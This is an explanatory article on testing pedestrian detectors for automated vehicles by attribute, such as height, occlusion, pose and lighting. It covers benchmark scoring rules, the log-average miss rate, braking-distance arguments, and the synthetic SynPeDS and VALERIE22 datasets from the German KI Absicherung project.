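# Testing Pedestrian Detectors by Attribute: Size, Occlusion, Pose, Clothing and Lighting

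## What it means to test a pedestrian detector by attribute

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in the images from a vehicle's camera. Automated vehicles depend on its output to brake or steer around someone on foot. Most detectors are deep neural networks, which learn what a pedestrian looks like from large numbers of example images. Developers usually evaluate such a network on a test set, a collection of images with every pedestrian already marked, and report one average score. Testing by attribute uses the same images and output but breaks the score down according to whether the pedestrian is tall or short, in full view or half hidden behind a parked car, in dark or bright clothes, and seen by day or at night. This shows whether the detector fails more often on some kinds of pedestrian than on others.

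### Scoring a detector

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangular box, a category such as pedestrian or car, and a confidence. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, describes the confidence as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, discards every prediction below it, and matches the rest to the pedestrians actually in the image.

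Tests usually decide whether a prediction matches a pedestrian by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Many tests count an IoU of 0.5 or more as a match, so this prediction would pass. If the box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000/6,000, or 0.33, and the prediction would fail.

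A miss, or false negative, is a real pedestrian with no matching prediction, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a prediction with no matching pedestrian. The box that sits 20 pixels off results in both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector responded to a real person. The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector misses, which equals one minus recall.

The tester chooses both thresholds, and a miss rate means little unless both are stated. A higher confidence threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, so pedestrian benchmarks often report a log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several levels of false alarms. The right IoU threshold depends on the vehicle. Fraunhofer points out that loose localisation may be enough where the system only has to detect that someone is there, while a function that tracks the whole moving body needs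 a tight fit.

The IoU threshold also affects comparisons between kinds of pedestrian. A distant person might fill a box of only 16 by 40 pixels. Shifting that box sideways by the same 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.23, which counts as a miss, while the nearer pedestrian still counted as found. Some of the gap between near and distant pedestrians can therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from the network's ability to recognise them.

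Several studies of attributes test networks for semantic segmentation instead of detectors. Such a network assigns a category, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. It outputs no boxes and does not separate individuals, so two pedestrians walking side by side come out as one region. The ordinary IoU for segmentation pools all the "person" pixels of a test set, so people close to the camera, who cover the most pixels, dominate it. *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, an article from the Lamarr Institute, a German machine-learning institute, proposes grouping the score by features of the scene and of the pedestrian instead. To score each pedestrian, the tester needs annotations that separate one person from the next, and then measures how well the predicted pixels cover each of them. A threshold can turn each score into found or missed. But "missed" then means that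 too few of the pedestrian's pixels were labeled "person", not that a box is missing, so miss rates from the two kinds of network are not directly comparable.

### Attributes, slices and systematic weaknesses

Semantic metadata are human-readable descriptions of an image or of one pedestrian in it, such as occlusion (how much of the person is hidden behind something else), clothing colour or time of day. Each type of description is a dimension, and each value on it is an attribute. For example, "dark clothing" is an attribute on the clothing colour dimension. A slice consists of all test samples that share an attribute or a combination of attributes.

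Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, put this into a simple notation. Every pedestrian $i$ in the test set $\mathcal{D}$ gets an error $e_i$, which is 0 if the network found the person and 1 if it did not. The error rate of a slice $\mathcal{S}$ is the average of these values over its members:

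$$\bar{e}|_{\mathcal{S}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} e_s$$

When misses are the only errors under study, the error rate of a slice is its miss rate. A systematic weakness is a slice that people can describe in words and on which the detector does clearly worse than on the whole test set. The threshold for "clearly" is a convention. Gannamaneni and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the average error rate in most of their experiments, but lowered it to the average for one network that failed on most pedestrians.

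An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. For example, a detector that misses 6% of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set has 600 misses. If one slice, say people in dark clothing at night, has 500 members and a miss rate of 30%, it contains 150 of those misses. The other 9,500 pedestrians account for 450, a miss rate of 4.7%. So 5% of the pedestrians account for a quarter of the misses, and someone in the slice is more than six times as likely to be missed as someone outside it. A second detector that missed 60% of the same slice but only 5.5% of pedestrians overall would have 300 misses in the slice and 250 elsewhere, and it would still rank above the first on average miss rate.

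A stricter target for the average would still allow a high miss rate in a small slice. Fraunhofer gives a detection rate of over 99% as an example of the usual safety expectations, which it says current networks do not meet. A detector that found 99% of these 10,000 pedestrians would still miss 100, and if all of them were in the slice of 500, the miss rate there would be 20%.

Detectors also make errors that follow no describable pattern, and a small slice can look weak because a few of these happen to fall in it. With an average miss rate of 6%, a slice of 20 pedestrians should contain about one miss. Three misses would make its miss rate 15%, well over the line of 1.5 times the average. Yet if misses were independent and random, a slice of this size would have three or more about 11% of the time. In the slice of 500, chance alone would produce about 30 misses and almost never more than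 50, so it is very unlikely to explain the 150 in the example.

The difference matters on the road because a vehicle gets more than one look at a pedestrian. If errors were independent from one camera frame to the next, a 6% miss rate would shrink to about 0.02% over three frames. That reduction can't be assumed for a systematic weakness, such as missing people in dark coats, because the pedestrian is still wearing the coat in the next frame. The Lamarr Institute notes that real traffic is continuous in time and content, unlike a randomly drawn test set, so a model that is weak for some feature in one scene will probably be weak in the scenes that follow.

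The definition requires that people can describe the slice in words. Without this requirement the search would be trivial, because a tester could put all 600 missed pedestrians into one group with a miss rate of 100%. Gannamaneni and colleagues make this point and also show how an automatic method can drift towards such a group. They ran DOMINO, a published algorithm that groups images by similarity and failure without using a fixed list of attributes, on an image classifier that had to recognise the people in some 200,000 celebrity portraits. The group that DOMINO ranked as weakest held 64% of all the classifier's errors, and its description was too generic to show what set these images apart. A developer can do little with such a group, whereas a description like "pedestrians in dark clothing at night" makes it clear which images to collect before retraining.

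The drawback is that a tester who works from a fixed list of dimensions can only find weaknesses along those dimensions, as Gannamaneni and colleagues concede, while a method like DOMINO might find one nobody had thought of. Adding dimensions quickly increases the number of slices, and the more slices a tester examines, the more will look weak by chance. Nine dimensions with two values each give 18 slices of a single attribute and 144 that combine two, or 162 in all.

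Some attributes, such as time of day, rain and fog, describe the scene and apply to everyone in the image. Others, such as height, pose, clothing and occlusion, can differ between two people standing next to each other, so they can't be recorded with one label for the whole image. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore treat each pedestrian, rather than each image, as one sample. This complicates tests of scene attributes, because 500 pedestrians at night may come from only a few dozen images. People in the same image share its street, its camera exposure and much else, so they are weaker evidence than 500 separate encounters would be. Some properties depend on both the pedestrian and the scene, such as whether a dark coat stands out against the wall behind it.

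Testing by attribute mostly leaves out false alarms, because a false alarm may be a litter bin or a shadow, which has no pedestrian attributes such as clothing. Sorting false alarms by attribute would require descriptions of nearly everything else that can appear in a street, so Gannamaneni and colleagues consider only missed detections. This is reasonable where a miss is the more dangerous error, but a detector can then look good on every slice by raising false alarms everywhere.

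A low score on one slice of the test data is not enough to identify the cause. The Lamarr Institute warns that a low score along one feature may result from several features interacting, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

### The German projects

Much of this approach was developed in KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), a German research project that ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Its budget was €41 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action paid €19.2 million. Fraunhofer IAIS, which coordinated the scientific work, lists 24 partners in its closing announcement, *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. Volkswagen led the consortium, which also included Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF, and several universities and research institutes. The project was the first of four AI projects in an initiative of the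 German car industry association, VDA.

The KI Absicherung project aimed to develop a method for arguing that an AI function in a car is safe, one that the whole industry could agree on and take to the standards committees. It used pedestrian detection as the example. Gimm and Schicktanz (2022) describe how the parts of the project fitted together in *KI Absicherung*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) final report on its share of the work. Some partners built the detectors, which worked on images from a single camera. Others produced a computer-rendered synthetic dataset with metadata. Others collected methods for finding and reducing weaknesses, and assembled the results into a safety argument. The partners did not claim a complete proof of safety for any actual detector. They started from the premise that a function this complex is hard to defend as safe without further measures around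 it.

The safety argument needed a list of everything that could matter to the detector, and one work package had to draw it up. The list was to cover road users, weather, objects and light, the properties of each, and what the partners already knew about physical effects and how one factor influences another. The result was to be an ontology, here meaning a structured vocabulary of the things that can occur in a scene and their possible properties, usable by both experts and computers.

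Herrmann, Witt and colleagues published such an ontology in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* (2022). They worked at Bosch, Valeo, Opel and Understand AI, which all took part in KI Absicherung. Their method starts by analysing the domain in which the detector will operate, and it includes features that matter only because the detector is a neural network. To demonstrate the method, they created a synthetic test dataset for a situation like those in the tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. *One Ontology To Rule Them All* (2022), a later proposal for describing traffic scenes, counts 22 sub-ontologies in their work and traces its structure to the scene model of PEGASUS, an earlier German project on automated driving. The paper also notes that their work focuses on pedestrians and on what hides them.

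Testers can use the ontology as a source of attributes to test. Gannamaneni and colleagues took inspiration from it for their own list, which includes age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and occlusion. Such an ontology records what experts consider relevant, so testing is still needed to find out which entries affect a detector. Testing cannot show that the experts included every relevant attribute.

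The work then moved partly to the railways. The safe.trAIn project, led by Siemens, began in January 2022, half a year before KI Absicherung ended. Siemens' *Digitalization and automation for driverless regional trains* lists 17 partners, a budget of about €23 million, and KI Absicherung as one of several projects on which safe.trAIn would build, so it is a loose successor. Driverless trains already ran in closed systems such as metro tunnels, but a regional train runs through open country and needs a detector for people, fallen trees or mud on the track. After an extension, the project ended in March 2025. According to *Safe.trAIn*, by the German standards institute DIN, the project's results included a published scheme for describing the conditions in which an automated train is meant to operate. The project also funded the study by Gannamaneni and colleagues, which is why they tested a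 network on railway images alongside two on road traffic.

The Safe AI Engineering project addresses the same topic for road traffic. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* reports that the project has 24 partners, runs for three years and has a budget of €34.5 million, half of it public money. It again uses pedestrian recognition as the test case and moves from static scenes to complex moving traffic.

### What safety standards have to do with it

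A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The manufacturer's claim that the system is safe applies only to these conditions.

Older vehicle safety standards fit neural networks badly. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses a person in dark clothing may have no such fault; it may work as built but not well enough. ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies of this kind. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI systems. It sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. Instead it gives principles for an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that each project has to make for its own system, and guidance on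 defining the system's inputs and on the datasets for training and testing. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a new project for general requirements on AI safety in road vehicles, as part of a planned ISO 8800 series.

Gannamaneni and colleagues connect this development to attribute testing. According to them, the upcoming standards and related research emphasize that data must be complete and of good quality, and mostly use the ODD to define completeness. An average score is poor evidence of such completeness because it depends on the mix of pedestrians in the test set. If the ODD includes night driving but only one test image in twenty shows a night scene, the average almost entirely reflects daytime performance.

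Attributes are also the easiest way to state the limits of safe use. Fraunhofer's example limits for a pedestrian detector cover people who are 50 to 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres from the vehicle, and less than half concealed. Fraunhofer adds that setting the exact values takes further investigation. To justify a limit of 50% concealment, a manufacturer would need to know the miss rate just below and just above it.

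## Height and occlusion classes in the pedestrian benchmarks

Public benchmarks have split their test sets by pedestrians' height in the image and by occlusion since 2009, so these two attributes have the longest record of published scores. Most papers compare detectors only on the "reasonable" subset, which contains fairly large, mostly visible pedestrians. None of the standard subsets has a boundary at 50% occlusion, which Fraunhofer gives as an example of a limit for safe use, so the benchmark scores can't show how quickly detection gets worse around that point.

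### Which pedestrians count

A pedestrian outside the subset under test is still in the image, and the detector may well find them. *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the Caltech dataset, handles this with ignore regions. The detector doesn't have to find a person in an ignore region, and a detection there doesn't count as a false alarm.

The Caltech team recorded about ten hours of video from a car in Los Angeles, at 640 by 480 pixels. For each partly hidden pedestrian, annotators drew one box around the visible part and another around the whole body, guessing where the hidden parts were. The two boxes give the occlusion:

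$$\text{occlusion} = 1 - \frac{\text{area of visible box}}{\text{area of full box}}$$

A pedestrian is partially occluded when 1 to 35% of the body is hidden, and heavily occluded when 35 to 80% is hidden. The team treated anyone more than 80% hidden as fully occluded. The reasonable subset includes everyone at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% occluded. Scoring always excludes people under 20 pixels tall or close to the image border, groups that annotators could not separate into individuals, and figures that might not be people.

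Caltech has 350,000 boxes but only about 2,300 different pedestrians, because annotators marked some frames by hand and software filled in the rest. Tests use every 30th frame, or one per second, for a total of 4,024 according to *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). Since a pedestrian stays in view for five seconds on average, the same person typically appears in several test frames.

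*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) builds on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 street images from 27 cities, mostly German, in which every person already had a pixel-by-pixel outline. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned it into a full-body box with a width of 0.41 times its height. The visible box is the tightest one around the outlined pixels, so annotators didn't have to judge occlusion by eye. The paper defines "occlusion ratio" as visible area over full area, which gives the visible share rather than the occluded share. The reasonable subset has the same limits as on Caltech. The score excludes cyclists, people sitting or in unusual postures, and fake people such as mannequins, posters and reflections.

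The fixed box width can make a pedestrian count as occluded when nothing is in front of them. A pedestrian 200 pixels tall gets a full box 82 pixels wide. If they stand sideways with their legs together and are only 50 pixels wide, the visible box fills 61% of the full one, so they count as 39% occluded and drop out of the reasonable subset. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025, first presented in 2022) show a scene in which the reasonable subset excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They attribute such cases to the sparse information in the boxes.

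*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes over 47,300 images taken by day and night in 31 cities across 12 European countries. Annotators estimated each person's full extent and assigned one of four occlusion levels, with boundaries at 10, 40 and 80%. The limits differ from those of the older benchmarks, as the table shows, so a "reasonable" score on EuroCity Persons covers somewhat smaller and more occluded people.

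| Benchmark | Subset | Height in pixels | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | near | 80 or more | none |
| Caltech | medium | 30 to 80 | none |
| Caltech | far | 30 or less | none |
| Caltech | reasonable | 50 or more | up to 35% |
| Caltech | heavy occlusion | 50 or more | 35 to 80% |
| CityPersons | reasonable | 50 or more | up to 35% |
| CityPersons | bare | 50 or more | up to 10% |
| CityPersons | partial | 50 or more | 10 to 35% |
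| CityPersons | heavy | 50 or more | over 35% |
| EuroCity Persons | reasonable | over 40 | under 40% |
| EuroCity Persons | small | 30 to 60 | under 40% |
| EuroCity Persons | occluded | over 40 | 40 to 80% |

EuroCity Persons ignores people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass. It also classes wheelchair users as riders, together with cyclists and motorcyclists, and the pedestrian score normally ignores riders. A detector could therefore miss every wheelchair user and everyone lying in the road without affecting its headline score. EuroCity Persons is stricter than CityPersons about posters and reflections, because it counts detecting one as a false alarm.

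### The log-average miss rate

All three benchmarks now use the log-average miss rate as their main score. To calculate it, the tester first matches detections to pedestrians at a confidence threshold $c$ and an IoU above 0.5. Each pedestrian can match only one detection, and any further detections of the same person are false alarms. From the true positives $tp$, misses $fn$ and false alarms $fp$, the tester gets a miss rate and a number of false positives per image:

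$$mr(c) = \frac{fn(c)}{tp(c)+fn(c)}, \qquad fppi(c) = \frac{fp(c)}{\text{number of images}}$$

Repeating this for many thresholds gives a curve. The tester reads the miss rate off the curve at nine levels of false positives per image, from 0.01 to 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale (0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1 and so on). If no threshold gives exactly the required level $f$, the tester uses the threshold $c_f$ that comes closest without exceeding it. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

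$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f}\log mr(c_f)\right)$$

Suppose the nine miss rates are 40, 34, 28, 23, 19, 16, 13, 11 and 9%. Their ordinary average is 21.4%, but their geometric mean is 19.1%, because a geometric mean gives more weight to low values. The detector's miss rate is 19% at only one of the nine points, and it ranges from 40% at the strictest point to 9% at the most lenient.

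Even the strict end of the range allows many false alarms for a moving car. At the EuroCity camera's 20 frames a second, 0.01 false positives per image is one every five seconds, and 1 per image is 20 every second. A vehicle would have to filter out most of these by comparing successive frames or using other sensors. Feifel and colleagues object that the average gives too little weight to the low thresholds at which a detector finds every pedestrian close to the car.

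### Scores from 2009 to 2026

The first Caltech results were poor on every subset. Dollár and colleagues tested seven detectors, none of them a deep neural network, and compared miss rates at one false positive per image. Log-average miss rates for the same detectors would be higher. For pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, the best detector missed 47% of those in full view, 71% of the partially occluded and 93% of the heavily occluded. Miss rates also rose as height decreased. Among people in full view, the lowest miss rate was 39% for near pedestrians, 72% for medium ones and 92% for far ones. A longer evaluation from the same group, also titled *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), covered sixteen detectors and six datasets, and results were again weak at low resolution and under partial occlusion.

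Neural networks reduced the miss rate on the reasonable subset much faster than the miss rate for occluded people. By 2017, Zhang and colleagues had a network with a log-average miss rate of 10.3% on Caltech's reasonable subset. Pretraining it on CityPersons, which has many more occluded people, reduced that to 9.2%. Pretraining also lowered the miss rate under heavy occlusion by about nine points, but it was still close to 60%.

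The table gives later log-average miss rates on CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. The CityPersons figures come from a comparison by Feifel and colleagues. The EuroCity Persons figures come from the first of the two tables on the benchmark's leaderboard, and that table appears to cover daytime pedestrians.

| Detector | Benchmark | Reasonable | Heavy or occluded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | CityPersons | 11.0% | 49.3% | 4.5 |
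| BGCNet (2020) | CityPersons | 8.8% | 43.9% | 5.0 |
| F2DNet (2022) | CityPersons | 8.7% | 32.6% | 3.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (submitted 2019) | EuroCity Persons | 10.1% | 38.1% | 3.8 |
| SPNet (submitted 2020) | EuroCity Persons | 4.2% | 21.6% | 5.1 |

On EuroCity Persons, the gap between the two subsets shrank from 28 to 17 percentage points, but the ratio grew because the score on the reasonable subset improved proportionally more. On CityPersons, the ratio fell with F2DNet. This second comparison is less reliable because it uses published scores, and any paper that excluded people who were almost completely hidden, as Caltech does, would have a lower score for that reason alone.

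The CityPersons comparison stops in 2022. In February 2026 the best EuroCity entry was still the one from March 2020, and the newest, from January 2024, was far behind it. Evidence on current detectors therefore comes from tests that don't use these rankings. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a widely used general-purpose detector, on KITTI, an older single-city driving dataset. It missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones. These are ordinary miss rates on a few hundred people, so they can't be compared with the log-average scores, but a ninefold difference gives no sign that the gap has closed. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) presents a new detector designed for occlusion, and its baseline still responds weakly or not at all to some partly visible people in CityPersons. The new detector's visible improvements over the baseline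 are mostly on these occluded cases.

The choice of training images accounts for part of the gap. Braun and colleagues trained two versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on pedestrians over 40 pixels tall, one only on those up to 40% occluded and the other on those up to 80% occluded. The first scored 7.4% on the reasonable subset and 50.8% on the occluded subset, while the second scored 7.9% and 34.2% (lower is better). A developer choosing by the headline score would have picked the first version, which was half a point better on the reasonable subset but almost 17 points worse on the occluded one.

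The share of the body that is hidden also doesn't show which part is hidden. Cars and other low objects mostly hide the legs. Braun and colleagues found that pedestrians with a hidden head were especially hard to detect, probably because the training data contained few of them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyzed the effect of occlusion joint by joint for several detectors trained on CityPersons. Miss rates were significantly higher when any joint was occluded, including in the common case where a vehicle hides all but the head and upper body.

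Some of these misses come from the scoring method. The benchmarks compare predictions with the full-body box, including the hidden part. If a parked car hides the lower 60% of a pedestrian and the detector draws a box exactly around the visible part, the IoU is 0.4 and the pedestrian counts as missed. In the KITTI experiment, 15% of the predicted boxes for largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible pedestrians.

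### From pixel height to distance

Pixel height depends on both the person's size and their distance. Onyenweaku and colleagues use the standard formula for a simple camera to estimate distance from height. Solved for the height in pixels $h$, it reads

$$h = \frac{f \cdot S}{z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $S$ the person's height and $z$ the distance. Someone twice as far away appears half as tall.

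Taking the focal length of the Cityscapes camera as about 2,260 pixels, an adult of 1.7 m falls below 50 pixels at about 77 m. A child of 1.0 m does so at about 45 m. (Feifel and colleagues, who used the camera's calibration data, equate 22 m with about 190 pixels for a person of 1.7 m. The formula gives 175 pixels at 22 m and 190 at 20 m. Their distance starts at the rear axle, some way behind the camera, which probably explains the difference.)

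Between 45 and 77 m, the reasonable subset of CityPersons counts the adult but not the 1.0 m child, so a detector could miss every child of that height in this range without affecting its score. The children who do count are more often than adults in the difficult part of the height range. At 30 to 45 m, a 1.0 m child is 50 to 75 pixels tall and an adult is 85 to 128. Zhang and colleagues found a log-average miss rate of 25.6% for pedestrians of 50 to 75 pixels, 7.2% for those of 75 to 100, and 7.9% for taller ones. Comparing children and adults at equal distance therefore mixes the effect of age with that of pixel height, and a tester who wants to isolate age has to compare people of similar pixel height.

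The same pixel limit also corresponds to different distances on different cameras. For Caltech, Dollár and colleagues estimate the distance in metres to a 1.8 m person as 1,800 divided by the person's height in pixels, which implies a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At that focal length, the 1.7 m adult drops out of the reasonable subset beyond 34 m, and the child beyond 20 m.

### Whether distant pedestrians should count

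One reason for ignoring distant pedestrians is that their annotations are unreliable. Dollár and colleagues found that annotators had trouble identifying people below 30 pixels. Distant pedestrians are also less relevant. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a detector must find someone crossing directly in front of the car more accurately than someone sitting on a distant bench.

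By that standard, even the reasonable subset gives too much weight to distant people. Feifel and colleagues divided the clearly visible pedestrians in the CityPersons validation set by height at 190 pixels, which corresponds to the distance an automated car needs to brake from 30 km/h. Only 348 were tall enough to count as foreground, and the other 1,269 were background. They trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs. The design with the worst average score on the reasonable subset, 11.6%, was second best in the foreground with 4.5%, although the confidence intervals there overlap. At a very low confidence threshold, 37 of the 44 detectors found every foreground pedestrian, and the other seven each missed one.

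In *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues measured the effect of distance directly. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and kept the weather and daylight constant. They placed pedestrians 2 to 120 m from the camera and tested a segmentation network on 1,196 of them. The IoU for individual pedestrians fell roughly linearly with distance, so the single IoU for the whole test set understated the network's performance on nearby pedestrians and overstated it on distant ones.

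Their proposal is to make the requirement depend on relevance, so that a detector may miss some distant people but has to find everyone who matters for safety. As a first version they used distance alone. For each distance $d$ they took the lowest IoU of any pedestrian $p$ up to that point, and then looked for the greatest distance at which this minimum still met a threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{dist}}(d) = \min\{\text{IoU}(p) \mid \text{dist}(p) \le d\}$$

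$$d\text{IoU}_{\delta} = \max\{d \mid \text{IoU}_{\text{dist}}(d) \ge \delta\}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the network found every pedestrian up to 33 m, and with 0.15, up to 54 m. Good results on many people can't make up for one bad miss in this measure, as they can in an average. But one wrong annotation can also determine the result. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an outlier at about 52 m to their own data processing, which had put two pedestrians into one box. The experiment also doesn't establish that distance itself lowers the IoU, because the same error in pixels lowers it more for a smaller figure.

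Distance is only a stand-in for danger, as Lyssenko and colleagues acknowledge, and they plan to add direction of movement and time to collision. Speed matters most for the choice of a height limit. Feifel and colleagues calculate the distance needed for emergency braking as

$$d_{\text{AEB}} = d_s + d_v + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + v \cdot t_{\text{proc}}$$

with a safety margin $d_s$ of 2 m, $d_v$ of 4 m from the rear axle to the front of the car, a processing time $t_{\text{proc}}$ of 0.4 seconds and a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3, which is typical of a slippery road. Here $v$ is the speed and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. They round the result for 30 km/h to 22 m. The same formula gives about 44 m at 50 km/h, 78 m at 70 km/h and 148 m at 100 km/h.

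At 50 km/h on such a road, the car must therefore react at roughly the distance where a 1.0 m child becomes too small for the reasonable subset. At 70 km/h, the same is true of an adult. At 100 km/h, an adult at the braking distance would be about 26 pixels tall in the Cityscapes camera, too small for any subset except Caltech's far class. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, braking from 100 km/h takes only about 66 m. An adult at that distance is still within range for the reasonable subset, but the distance is well beyond the child's range.

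Dollár and colleagues based their height classes on a speed of 55 km/h, at which a 30-pixel adult in their camera is four seconds away. They considered people farther away less relevant. At 110 km/h the same person is only two seconds away, so that reason for ignoring smaller figures no longer holds. A longer focal length or a sharper sensor would make distant people larger in the image, but a manufacturer would still need test results for them before including fast roads in the ODD.

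## The synthetic pedestrians of the KI Absicherung project

Benchmarks such as CityPersons record a pedestrian's height and occlusion but little about clothing, pose or light. The KI Absicherung project got this information by rendering its images from 3D models of streets and people. A renderer needs every pedestrian's position, pose and clothing to draw the scene, so the software can save these details with each image. Stauner, Blank and colleagues (2022) describe the project's dataset in *SynPeDS* and don't claim that it is complete or free of bias.

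### KI-A, SynPeDS and VALERIE22

The project produced its images in nine batches, called tranches, which some publications call KI-A. SynPeDS (Synthetic Pedestrian Dataset) is the version prepared for publication. It has over 200,000 images but leaves out tranches 1 and 2 and part of tranche 7. Researchers use the two names loosely, and tranche 3 appears under both. Stauner and colleagues report "SynPeDS" scores from a network trained on tranches 1 to 7, including tranches omitted from SynPeDS. A published score may therefore be based on different images from those a reader can obtain.

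Intel, one of the project partners, also built its own dataset, VALERIE22 (Grau and Hagn, 2023). Korbinian Hagn worked on both datasets. His dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024), reprints the SynPeDS paper and lists eight VALERIE sequences, which contain between 480 and 10,855 images each and 19,266 in total. The largest sequence, with more than half of the images, shows 700 scenes repeatedly under different light.

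Anyone can download VALERIE22 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. SynPeDS took longer to come out. In December 2022 Stauner and colleagues announced a licence for academic and commercial users, but in 2023 Grau and Hagn still described the dataset's publication as in preparation. Hagn's dissertation, dated January 2024, describes it as available, under terms that let companies use it for research and for developing test methods.

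### From street description to image

For VALERIE22, the process starts with a description of the street: its width, the width of the sidewalk, the surface materials, and whether the street runs past tall houses, suburban homes or a park. A generator turns this description into a 3D model. For one sequence, Intel varied the sidewalk's width from 1 to 15 m and the street's from 3 to 24 m.

A second program fills the street with cars, trees, signs and people. For each part of the street, it chooses from a list of permitted 3D models and places them at a set density. In two sequences whose settings Grau and Hagn print, the density of people is the same on the road as on the sidewalk. Such scenes have far more people in front of the car than ordinary traffic does. Before each rendering, the software can also move objects or the camera, or change the time of day and thus the sun's position.

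SynPeDS relies more on manual design. Its scenes use five junction layouts, and software generates only parts of each scene. Some of the 3D people come from public libraries, and the project made others when it needed particular attributes or movements. The software can change a pedestrian's clothing and orientation from one frame to the next.

To get realistic poses, the project partners recorded people wearing motion sensors and transferred their movements to the skeletons of the 3D models. SynPeDS includes people lying, crawling and sitting, which matters for testing because the benchmarks mostly exclude these poses. Stauner and colleagues found no such poses in PedX, a dataset of real pedestrians, although PedX has more variety in arm movements.

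Two companies rendered the published images. Accenture Song used Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine, which is fast but needs carefully optimised 3D models. BIT Technology Solutions used Blender Cycles, which calculates how light travels through the scene and reproduces soft shadows, reflections and indirect light more accurately. The partners included this more accurate pipeline because nobody knew how realistic the images had to be for training and testing. Intel developed a third pipeline, whose data were to follow in a sister project, KI Data Tooling. The aim of that project was methods and tools for generating high-quality synthetic data, according to dSPACE, a company that took part in it.

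Intel also used Blender Cycles to render VALERIE22, and each frame took about 10 to 15 minutes on its servers. At that rate, one machine would need between 3,200 and 4,800 hours to render the 19,266 images. Neither Stauner and colleagues nor Grau and Hagn report the cost of an image or a 3D person.

Rendered images are cleaner than photographs, so Intel ran them through a simulated camera that adds random noise, sets the exposure automatically, and imitates the blur and coloured edge fringes caused by lenses. Intel tuned the simulation to resemble the Cityscapes camera. VALERIE22 contains every image with and without these effects, so a tester can measure how much they change a detector's results.

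Finally, the software exports the labels: an outline and a box for each pedestrian, a 3D box in metres, and the metadata. The 3D box separates a person's real size from their distance, whereas pixel height depends on both. In one published example, the 3D box is 1.75 m high.

The standard SynPeDS camera has a 60° horizontal field of view and an image width of 1,920 pixels, which gives a focal length of about 1,660 pixels. A 1.7 m adult is therefore less than 50 pixels tall in the image beyond about 57 m, and a 1.0 m child beyond about 33 m. Both distances lie between those for the Caltech and Cityscapes cameras.

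### What the metadata contain

SynPeDS identifies each pedestrian through five linked numbers, which stand for the image, the individual in the image, the 3D model, the recorded movement and the camera. A tester can use them to find every image of the same 3D person, or every image with the same movement. More than 50 further entries describe the pedestrian and the surroundings. They include:

- position relative to the car and on a map of the scene, and the direction of the hips and head
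- the share of the body that is hidden, the number of visible and hidden joints, and the type of object in front
- colour contrast with the background
- the difference in height between shoulders and toes, a simple measure of pose that is large for someone standing and close to zero for someone lying down
- the direction and elevation of the sun, the weather, and whether the road is wet

Not every image has all of these. Hagn describes the metadata in tranches 1 to 3 as very limited. Tranche 4 added the identity of the 3D model, and tranche 5 added occlusion. Stauner and colleagues refer to a common specification for all the data, but Hagn notes that the companies developed their pipelines independently and implemented some labels and metadata differently. A tester who combines images from both pipelines should check that a field means the same thing in both.

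The table shows most of the record that Grau and Hagn print for one pedestrian in VALERIE22, with rounded values.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `bb` | 13 × 46 pixels | box around the whole body |
| `bb_vis` | 2 × 3 pixels | box around the visible part |
| `distance` | 69.9 | distance from the camera in metres |
| `truncated` | false | the image border does not cut the person off |
| `total_pixels_object` | 315 | pixels the body would cover with nothing in front |
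| `total_visible_pixels_object` | 6 | pixels of the body in the actual image |
| `occluder_ids` | 342 | number of the object in front |
| `occluder_pixels` | 309 | body pixels which that object covers |
| `occlusion` | 0.981 | hidden share of the body |
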